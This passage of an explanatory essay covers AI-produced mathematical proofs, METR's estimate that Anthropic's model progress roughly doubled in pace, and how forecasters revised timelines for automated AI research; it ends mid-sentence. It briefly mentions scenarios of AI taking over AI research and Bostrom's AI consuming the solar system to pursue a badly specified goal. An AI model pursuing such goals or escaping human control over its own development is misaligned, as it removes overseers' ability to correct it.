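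The determinant and the permanent of an $n \times n$ matrix both add up products that take one number from each row and column, in every possible way. The only difference is that the determinant gives half the products a minus sign, and the resulting cancellation makes it quick to compute. Leslie Valiant conjectured in the 1970s that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, and that the number of additions and multiplications it requires must grow faster than any fixed power of $n$.

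Aaronson (2026) explains the two bounds in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Anthropic's proof shows that the calculation needs at least about $e^{c(\log n)^{4/3}}$ steps, where $c$ is a positive constant, and OpenAI's gives a bound of the same form with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds eventually exceed any fixed power $n^k$, which equals $e^{k \log n}$. They are far below the roughly $2^n$ steps that the best known method takes, so the number of steps actually needed is still unknown.

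Both proofs came with Lean code. A day later, Aaronson was still working out how they avoid the obstacles that had defeated earlier attempts. He thought their techniques looked similar, and he mentioned no independent check like the one for the Riemann proof. A lucky run by one model is a less likely explanation because two companies produced proofs within hours of each other, although OpenAI may have published when it did because Anthropic had.

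Aaronson's view of the larger P versus NP problem has changed much less. The problem is whether every puzzle whose answer is quick to check is also quick to solve, and most experts think the answer is no. Aaronson was 97% confident that the answer is no, then dropped to 95% after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a related assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The new proofs brought him back to 96%. He thinks AI could settle P versus NP tomorrow or in a year, and says he has no idea which.

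The same day, three computer scientists, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, posted a faster method for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Its running time grows in direct proportion to the size of the network. Whether such a method existed had been an open question for decades. The best earlier method of its kind was already extremely close to this speed, so the practical gain is probably small. The researchers credit the main ideas entirely to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and say they verified and simplified the result.

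This case is better evidence than the Riemann proof of what publicly available models can do, because OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and the three researchers describe their own intellectual contribution as minimal. Their paper suggests that AI's new mathematical ability wasn't confined to companies' unreleased models. However, the result depends on ordinary human checking, and Aaronson reported it only a day after it appeared.

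### Why a safety researcher names the Riemann proof

Yudkowsky's criterion is unusual among claims about turning points because it refers to a problem named in advance. In a post quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he says that a proof of the hypothesis has been the obvious warning sign of dangerously advanced AI for three decades. He argues that the methods behind the proof should work for anything with a definite test, including some of the work of improving AI. He compares the proof to a company enriching a million tons of uranium to 15%, which is too low for a weapon but shows that the process works.

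Naming the problem in advance avoids a bias in judging AI's mathematical results. If a company tries thousands of open problems and publishes those it solves, the list will consist of problems that happened to suit its model. Mowshowitz makes this point about earlier successes, which could have been famous problems that were easier for AI than they looked. This objection applies much less to the Riemann Hypothesis, because people had treated it as the hardest test long before any AI could attempt it.

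But nobody had shown that an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis would be dangerous. People chose it mainly because it was famous and very hard. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom imagines an AI that turns the solar system into computing material to prove it. That story is about a badly specified goal and doesn't predict how capable an AI would need to be to find a proof.

Understanding AI raises the possibility that the ability won't spread far beyond mathematics and code, so models could solve the hardest problems but still struggle to plan a wedding. METR's finding that models failed to design useful AI evaluations gives this view some support, because designing evaluations is part of AI research and its results can't be checked automatically, as Lean checks proofs. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore stronger for the parts of AI research that a computer can check, such as making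 training code run faster, than for deciding what to study.

The proof surprised forecasters. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, had given a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year, according to Understanding AI, and the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted Riemann proof around 2050. This surprise doesn't by itself show that the models' ability jumped. A proof, like an exact-answer test, earns no credit for being nearly right, so forecasters had few ways to tell how close the models were.

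| Observer | Event | Criterion | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willison | Coding agents, November 2025 | The first result is usually right | His daily work, and similar accounts from other programmers |
| Willison | Fable-class models, from June 2026 | The model solves a problem given a goal and tools | Single cases, such as the Safari fault and the beep |
| Willison | 3D modelling and games, September–October 2026 | The game is fun | His own projects, and games he saw at two conferences |
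| Ball | Three working practices, 2026 | They change how he sees software development | Experience at Amp, without measurements |
| Baker | Results of early September 2026 | Breakthroughs arrive faster than he can write about them | Formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the Navier–Stokes announcement |
| Keating | Riemann proof, November 2026 | The result goes far beyond October's | Several independent formal checks of the proof |
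| Yudkowsky | Riemann proof, November 2026 | People had named the problem in advance as a warning sign | The same checks, but only indirect evidence about AI research |

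## Has the pace changed again since late 2025?

Anthropic has probably been improving its models faster since late 2025, perhaps about twice as fast as before. There is much weaker evidence that the whole field has sped up again after its 2024 acceleration, which Epoch AI linked to reasoning models. Most of what outsiders know about Anthropic's pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR based its conclusions partly on models that Anthropic hasn't released. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

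### METR's access to Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. The team held about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, most of which it used to analyse the data.

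According to passages that Mowshowitz quotes, METR saw benchmark scores for Anthropic's internal models and sample tasks from those benchmarks. It also saw data on training compute (the computation Anthropic uses to train models), staff numbers, code output, spending on AI agents, and how efficiently Anthropic's training methods turned computation into better models. The interviews excluded some particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld information in a few cases.

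In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether the findings depended on the missing material, which they did. METR acknowledges that readers must therefore trust its judgement far more than they should have to on a question this important. It adds that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to fit it all together.

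### How METR measured the change

METR's main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also covers unreleased models and, as Todd notes, probably uses more internal benchmarks. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. If $b$ is the old pace and $b'$ is the new one, its estimate is

$$\frac{b'}{b} \approx 1.9 \quad \text{(95\% interval 1.5 to 2.8)}.$$

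At that rate, models improve almost as much in one year as they did in 23 months at the old pace. In a passage quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR makes the same comparison, saying that Anthropic's models appear to have gained as much on benchmarks in the past year as they did between October 2023 and October 2025.

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty within METR's preferred analysis. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other ways of handling the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace. At the low end, Anthropic would have gained only about five extra weeks of progress over the year. The preferred estimate is well above that, but readers who can't inspect the data can't judge which analysis is best.

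METR's overall judgement, which also takes account of the hidden evidence, is that Anthropic is improving its models at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the METR staff who worked on the project hold this view, though they had some disagreements. The judgement applies only to tasks with a clear goal and a clear way to grade the result.

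The ratio also depends on the estimate of the earlier pace. METR warns that Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow. If the true pace before October 2025 was 25% higher than measured, the same recent progress would be a 1.5-fold acceleration instead of a 1.9-fold one.

METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case its scores could be the better guide to real ability.

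### What Epoch's public data show

The highest score by a public model on Epoch AI's index rose at a steady 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026. For a rough comparison with METR's result, the table shows the average yearly gain on the index for Anthropic's best public model and for the best model from any company. The earlier period runs from the release of Claude 3 Opus to the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the later periods all start with the release of Sonnet 4.5.

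| Period | Anthropic, points a year | All companies, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 29 February 2024 to 29 September 2025 | 12.9 | 14.8 |
| 29 September 2025 to 28 May 2026 | 16.4 | 17.7 |
| 29 September 2025 to 9 June 2026 | 22.4 | 18.0 |
| 29 September 2025 to 1 September 2026 | 16.8 | 13.5 |

Up to the release of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, Anthropic's best score rose 1.7 times as fast as in the earlier period. This is close to METR's estimate, and it doesn't rely on Anthropic's choice of benchmarks. But ending the measurement on the day of a major release exaggerates the pace. No public model in Epoch's data had beaten Fable 5 by the start of September, and extending the measurement to then reduces the ratio to 1.3. Ending it in May, 12 days before Fable 5's release, also gives about 1.3.

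For all companies together, the ratio is 1.2 up to May or June and 0.9 up to September. These ratios are little evidence of a second acceleration at the public frontier, and they support Epoch's use of one line. Uncertainty in individual scores also matters over such short periods. A 3-point error in Fable 5's score would change Anthropic's pace up to June by more than 4 points a year.

Some of Anthropic's faster progress came from catching up. In September 2025 its best public model was 3 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5, and Anthropic took the record in June 2026. If Anthropic had improved only as much as the record rose, its pace up to June would have been 18 points a year, or 1.4 times its earlier pace. That ratio matches METR's figure for all developers, but probably by coincidence, because METR used a different index.

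Revenue growth has also sped up, but this can happen without any one company growing faster, so it isn't necessarily separate evidence of acceleration. In Todd's figures, the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. He attributes this to Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. Suppose one company earns \$90 million and grows 3.5-fold each year, while another earns \$10 million and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year and 5.1-fold in the second.

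### A jump at Mythos or a steeper slope?

Companies use new models internally before releasing them, so Epoch's September data on public models can't rule out a recent speed-up in models that Anthropic had not yet released. If the delay before release were constant, a chart of public models would show the same bend as a chart of internal models, only later. If the delay grew, public progress would look slower than internal progress.

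METR's data include three unreleased Anthropic models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by a return to the old pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

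Rough numbers are enough to check his argument. Progress at 1.9 times the old pace for a year would add almost 11 months of extra progress. Todd had estimated that Mythos delivered six months of progress in about two months, or four extra months. If the old pace had applied for the rest of the year, Anthropic would have made 16 months of progress in 12, an average of 1.33 times the old pace. A single jump would have to be nearly three times as large as Todd's estimate to explain METR's result.

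The gap is smaller if an analyst fits a line to all the models instead of comparing the start and end of the year, because a jump in the middle makes the fitted line steeper. If the models are spread evenly over the year, a four-month jump halfway through would make the slope 1.5 times the old one. That is at the bottom of METR's 95% interval, so a single jump of this size is possible but doesn't fit well.

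Later models provide a better test because the two explanations predict different results for them. This table shows the average pace since October 2025 in each case, as a multiple of the old pace.

| Measured up to | One four-month jump in April 2026 | Pace doubled from October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 1.50 | 2 |
| October 2026 | 1.33 | 2 |
| October 2027 | 1.17 | 2 |

The measured acceleration seems to have risen so far. Anthropic's system card (technical report) for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. According to Infobae, METR explains that its own figure is higher because it added data from newer, unreleased models. An earlier system card, for Claude Opus 5.5, gave a figure of at least 1.5, according to Mowshowitz. Because that was a minimum, it isn't clear that the estimate rose between the two system cards.

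The rise from 1.7 to 1.9 is modest evidence for a steeper slope. Both figures are well within METR's uncertainty, and Model 4 might be another one-time jump. If Anthropic made an unusually large advance with every new generation, the result would in practice be a faster pace, so the two explanations differ only if those advances stop.

The most direct test would be to measure the pace using only Mythos and later models. Mythos and Model 4 are about six months apart, so the gain between them should equal six months of progress at the old pace if that pace has returned, and about twelve months if it has doubled. If the error in each model's score is typically equivalent to two months of progress, the error in the difference is about three months, so this test could be useful but not conclusive. Another year of models would make the answer much clearer.

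Anyone repeating the test would also need to date all the models the same way, because a developer can finish a model months before releasing it. Using release dates for older models and completion dates for newer ones would shorten the measured time between them, so progress would appear to speed up even if its pace were constant.

Much of the earlier public argument about Mythos couldn't have settled whether the pace had changed. Some people placed Mythos on the trend of Epoch's index and others placed it ahead of the trend on AECI, but a commenter on Todd's site pointed out that both claims used the same scores from Anthropic. METR's results for additional models are therefore more informative than another analysis of the old data would be.

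### Is AI causing the acceleration?

METR's claim about the cause is less certain than its measurement of the pace. It guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in research. If Anthropic is now progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, it would still be progressing about 1.2 times as fast without the extra help from AI.

METR, which saw Anthropic's compute figures, is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. This doesn't rule out a role for compute. Anthropic was already using more of it every year before October 2025, which contributed to the earlier pace of progress, so compute would have had to grow even faster to make the trend steeper. Mythos might still have been an unusually large model, as Todd suspected from its price, because a company can put more of its planned compute into one model.

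Even with compute ruled out, the cause could be something other than AI, such as hiring, better training data or a few good ideas that people would have had anyway. METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and Anthropic's measurements suggest the same. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company rates its research work from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where AI does the work without human involvement. At AL4, Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while people oversee it. The share of work at AL4 rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

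So Claude led almost none of the research in the first months after the supposed change of pace. It could still have assisted, and METR says most of the acceleration in research comes from AI assistance rather than AI working alone. More than 90% of Anthropic's AI research work now involves AI at least as a collaborator.

These percentages measure how much of the work Claude does, not how fast the work gets done. If Claude did 26% of the work and people spent no time on that share, the same staff could complete 1.35 times as much. They could double their output if Claude also saved them about a third of their time on the rest. That is plausible, but Anthropic would have to measure the time saved to show that it happened. The company also acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work.

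### How much faster do researchers work?

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than METR estimates. In informal Slack polls, those using the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers the polls very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

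The second point explains much of the difference between 12 and 2. Suppose half the time on a research project goes to human work and the other half to waiting for experiments to run. If people do their half 12 times as fast, the project takes

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2 \times 12} \approx 0.54$$

of its original time, which makes it about 1.85 times as fast. A sixfold improvement would already have made it 1.7 times as fast, so doubling individual productivity would have changed the overall pace very little. Staff could therefore be right about their own work even if METR is right about the company.

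They could also be wrong about their own work. In METR's early 2025 experiment, developers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate how much coding agents increase researchers' output, using data on merged code instead of opinions. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies that coding agents alone more than doubled an individual researcher's output. This was his own view, and others at METR disagreed. He also said that Claude had checked the mathematics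 but no other person had.

A simple version of such a calculation shows what the conclusion depends on. If a share $s$ of a researcher's effort goes into code, and the rest of the job is no faster, a standard model gives

$$\text{increase in output} = 8^s.$$

Output doubles if code takes a third of the effort, and rises by about half if it takes a fifth. Kwa assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before, which is doubtful because programmers complain that agents write too much code. If agents use twice as many lines for the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold, and output rises to 1.6 times its earlier level when code takes a third of the effort.

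None of these calculations measures how fast models improve. Researchers who produce twice as much may run out of computing power for their experiments or find that the next improvement is harder to make. For these reasons, METR had thought a large acceleration would be surprising. It changed its mind partly because of evidence it couldn't publish.

### What Anthropic had disclosed

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic called the speed-up from AI significant but put it below twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a true factor above 2 plausible. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated an implied acceleration of 1.97 from one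 of the company's main indicators.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to matter scientifically, but a reader of the public version could easily have imagined a much lower number. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

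METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low. It also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Outsiders would benefit most from the scores and completion dates of the unreleased models, which would let them test whether the pace had changed. Publishing these would reveal less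 about Anthropic's methods than publishing the evidence on what caused the speed-up.

Anthropic and METR agree, but METR relied on the company's data, so this isn't independent confirmation. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome signs of fast progress. But its chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down, and METR's criticism of the August report suggests that the company had been understating its pace.

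### Does the speed-up extend to harder work?

AECI mostly measures tasks whose answers are easy to check. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that the acceleration may not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define. If Anthropic used AI mainly to improve training on tasks that a computer can grade, AECI could rise twice as fast while progress on messy tasks continued at the same pace. METR later found that models designed no useful AI evaluations, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

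METR also gives reasons why it may have underestimated the acceleration. Some of the growth rates it saw had recently increased again, and AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than models' real-world effects. Automating more research could speed up progress further. Outsiders will find these points hard to weigh because Anthropic removed much of the relevant evidence.

### Could faster progress feed on itself?

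A doubling of pace leads to another only if better AI speeds up research more than the remaining problems slow it down. A July note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, listed in METR's *Notes*, discusses a paper that models whether this feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself.

If AI improves in equal steps, and each step multiplies the speed of research by $k$ but makes the next step $d$ times as hard, then each step takes $d/k$ times as long as the one before. For example, if each step makes research 50% faster and the next step 20% harder, a 12-month step is followed by steps of 9.6 and 7.7 months. If each step makes the next one 60% harder instead, the following steps take 12.8 and 13.7 months. AI makes researchers more productive in both cases, but progress keeps speeding up only in the first.

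Real feedback would also depend on computing power, because even a very fast researcher has to wait for experiments. METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. However, its view of these limits changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in its conclusion. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published report, so outsiders can't use the report to estimate $k$ or $d$.

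## How do such judgements change forecasts?

A lasting change of pace should bring a forecast forward much more than a one-off jump, but the two are hard to tell apart for the first few months. Some forecasters read too much into Claude Mythos in April 2026. Others expected too little acceleration that year, and moved their predicted dates years earlier after METR reported on Anthropic in November.

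### A target 30 points away

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when AI will score 30 points above the current record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the record is rising by 15 points a year.

| What changes today | Calculation | Months to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 ÷ 15 | 24 |
| A one-off jump of 5 points | 25 ÷ 15 | 20 |
| The pace doubles | 30 ÷ 30 | 12 |
| Both | 25 ÷ 30 | 10 |

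The jump saves four months and the doubling saves a year. For a target 60 points away, the jump would still save four months, but the doubling would save two years.

An attention event saves no time directly, though it may attract investment. If the extra money made progress 10% faster from the second year on, the target would be reached about a month early. A threshold effect doesn't change the record either, but it may show that the forecaster set the target too high. If agents are good enough for some job at 25 points instead of 30, the forecast date for that job becomes four months earlier.

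Mistaking a one-time jump for a faster pace throws a forecast off by much more time than the jump itself saves. Suppose that after two months a new model scores 7.5 points above the old record. Ordinary progress accounts for 2.5 of those points and a jump for the other 5, which saves four months at the old pace. With 22.5 points left, the target is still 18 months away at that pace. A forecaster who extends the last two months assumes 45 points a year and expects to reach the target in six months, a year too soon.

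The opposite mistake leads to a forecast error almost as large. If the pace really has doubled, the record will rise 5 points in the first two months and the target will be 10 months away. A forecaster who dismisses the extra 2.5 points as a chance result from one model will expect it to take 20 months.

### Surveys, panels and prediction sites

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, and again in the autumn of 2023. It asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2022 researchers gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2060, and in 2023 they gave it a 50% chance by 2047. GPT-4 also came out between the two surveys, so the change wasn't necessarily a response to ChatGPT. The answers depended more on the wording of the question than on the year it was asked. When AI Impacts asked about machines taking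 over every occupation instead of every task, the 2023 answer was 2116.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters. Its report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gave median forecasts for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), assuming it arrives this century, of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Under the survey's demanding definition, an AI had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

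The institute says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Its forecasters have done so before. In its 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. An AI did so in July 2025. This record is a good reason to move the panel's benchmark forecasts earlier, but a weaker reason to move its AGI forecast, which also depends on occupations whose work no benchmark covers.

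Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, predict when someone will announce the first "weakly general" AI. When a user opened a related prediction market, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, the Metaculus forecast was 18 October 2025. On 26 July 2026 the forecast was 23 August 2028, although programmers had by then spent months describing a breakthrough in coding agents.

The question's criteria explain much of this, because none of them concerns coding. One system has to do all of the following:

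- pass a strict Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person;
- solve Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to;
- score at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from images of the pages;
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

In February 2026, Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reported a claim by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that only the Atari game remained of the question's four tests. But he credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the pronoun puzzles and GPT-4 with the SAT, and the question requires a single system to pass all four. One user of the prediction market gave this requirement and the Atari game as reasons for betting against an early date. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing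 test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four, because it is the only one in which somebody actively tries to make the system fail.

Companies have little commercial reason to build a system that meets all four criteria or to arrange the tests. The median can also drift later without anyone becoming more pessimistic. If a forecaster gives the question a steady 29% chance of resolving in any year, her median is always two years away, so the date moves a month later every month. The Metaculus date is therefore poor evidence about whether AI progress slowed.

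### Overreaction to Mythos

Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted the rise in Mythos's capability score into time horizons. It got 2.86 doublings in the two months after Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours:

$$12 \times 2^{2.86} \approx 87 \text{ hours.}$$

The estimate of 87 hours is well above the interval METR gave for an early version of Mythos. METR couldn't measure the model well enough to rule that figure out, but the conversion behind it depends on the assumption that a jump on one company's index would carry over in full to another measure.

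Todd, writing that spring, was more careful. He thought it was too early to tell whether three months of fast releases were the start of an acceleration, because one model should barely change the best estimate of a trend. He expected something like AGI in three to four years if existing trends continued, and in one to two years if they had accelerated. His forecast therefore differed by about two years depending on whether Mythos was a jump or a change of pace.

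Todd also checked whether AI could have caused the acceleration. Anthropic's researchers had said in February that Opus 4.6 doubled their productivity, and on average they said Mythos quadrupled it. Todd distrusted these reports and preferred the 1.6-fold estimate of Ryan Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Because research also needs computing power, he calculated that this gain would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. That was too little to explain most of the jump Mythos had made on Anthropic's index.

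Todd's most useful step was to list in advance what would change his mind:

- Mythos's time horizon at 80% reliability;
- whether the next one or two big releases were also above trend;
- whether Anthropic kept up its faster revenue growth after catching up with OpenAI;
- better estimates of how much AI speeds up researchers;
- the price of renting AI chips.

Todd's choice of chip prices was unusual. He reasoned that if AI workers become more valuable, companies will pay more for the chips that run them. Chip prices normally fall by about 30% a year, but they had risen by 30% in four months. Todd acknowledged that the rise could be a temporary effect of demand for coding agents.

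In the first public results, Mythos's 80% horizon fell well short of Todd's figure, and Claude Fable 5 scored slightly below Epoch's trend. Someone following these two indicators would reasonably have concluded by July that the pace of progress had not changed. In November, METR's better estimate of how much AI speeds up research suggested that it had, at least for Anthropic. Todd's list was sound, but the public indicators could reveal little about models that Anthropic hadn't released.

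His essay also mentions a common argument for a much faster trend, that an AI able to plan and correct itself over several weeks should soon manage several months. A commenter on the essay objected that junior programmers who can handle a task lasting weeks can't necessarily direct a project lasting years. If the objection is right, a forecaster shouldn't assume that time horizons will grow ever faster just because they have become long.

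### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The group publishes its forecasts often and gives reasons, so its changes of mind are easier to examine than those of most forecasters.

Expectations of fast progress had fallen after GPT-5. Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had taken seriously the arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have produced a time horizon of 8 hours by August. GPT-5 fell almost two doublings short of that, even though he calculated that horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, about 50% faster than the historical rate of once every 210 days.

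The table shows how two of the AI Futures authors then revised their medians, the dates by which they gave each milestone a 50% chance of being reached. An *automated coder* is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A *superhuman AI researcher* is an AI that the company would prefer to the best human researchers in the world for the whole of AI research.

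| Forecast made | Milestone | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains April's change. METR's new task suite showed a faster trend, and new models had stayed on it. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Impressed by Opus 4.6, he also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years of work to one.

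Shortening the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 cuts any wait by 27%, while judging a lower requirement to be enough saves a fixed 1.6 doublings, or about six months. Even with both changes, steady doubling from Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of about an hour would take until late 2029 to reach a working year of 2,000 hours. Kokotajlo's median of mid-2028 therefore also depends on his view that the doublings will get faster, which Todd's commenter disputed.

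By August the authors had become dissatisfied with time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred to extrapolate *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In their simple version, uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2 and the level for an automated coder at 20. If $T$ is the doubling time, the wait is

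$$T \times \log_2 \frac{20 - 1}{2 - 1} \approx 4.2\,T.$$

Kokotajlo's estimate of $T$ was five months, which gives a date around May 2028. The evidence for $T$ came largely from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. At face value, that is a doubling every two months and an automated coder by spring 2027. But the last survey was about Mythos, which was ahead of trend. The forecasters treated Mythos as a jump instead of ordinary progress, and spread the gain over the time it would have taken if Mythos had arrived on schedule. This lengthened $T$ to 3.5 months and pushed the forecast date about six months later, to November 2027. Kokotajlo chose five months partly out of respect for colleagues who thought uplift was growing more slowly.

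*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says he became slightly more confident because three methods, based on time horizons, uplift and company revenue, had given him nearly the same date. This agreement was weak support because he had guessed the inputs to all three, and the update acknowledges that the forecasters might have favoured numbers that confirmed their existing views. Brendan Halstead instead widened his forecast, lowering the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60% to allow for things the model left out.

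Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's November findings to mean that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, Kokotajlo had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, even though his forecast was the most aggressive in the group.

The authors had also compared reality with *AI 2027*. In an earlier round, they judged overall progress to be about 65% as fast as in the scenario, but Second Thoughts pointed out that the speed-up of research was only 17% of what they had predicted. In November they judged the speed-up to be five months ahead of the scenario. Research had probably sped up during 2026, but such a large reversal also shows that the earlier estimates of the speed-up were poor. The forecasts depend heavily on this speed-up, which people outside the companies can hardly measure.

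### How much should METR's report have moved them?

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to date a superhuman AI researcher after METR's report.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Filter their full model for simulated futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extend recent progress in research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas to test | July or September 2027 |
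| Extend the growth in how much each ECI point adds to research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff's reports of their own uplift | Mid-2028 |

The dates are close together, but they support one another less than dates from five separate studies would, because nearly all the methods rely on data from Anthropic and some use the same staff reports. The authors published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they warned that their modelling might contain errors.

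A weakness of the February date is that it relies on the model's most extreme assumptions, because it comes only from simulated futures with such a large speed-up, and those were rare. At the bottom of METR's range, the overall pace is 1.3 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. AI's own contribution would then be a factor of 1.24, hardly more than Todd's estimate of 1.2 in the spring. A forecaster should give that possibility some weight, especially since smaller speed-ups were much more likely in her own model. The forecasters did so to some extent, and their overall judgement, that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress, is less extreme than the filtered model's result.

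Toby Ord, a philosopher, offered another reason for a smaller update. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, he thinks Mythos's unusually large training run produced a one-off jump, and that the remaining scores show progress only 1.4 times as fast as before. In the worked forecast, reaching the 30-point target would take 17 months at 1.4 times the old pace and about 13 months at METR's figure of 1.9. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that the scores were only the part of the evidence Anthropic hadn't removed, and that METR had relied more on the rest. That is a fair defence of METR, but it can't persuade a reader who hasn't seen the rest of the evidence. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, looked for public data that would cast doubt on METR's result and ended up convinced by the result.

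Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling of overall pace would matter more than it sounds. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't work on the report or see the full version. Her argument goes like this:

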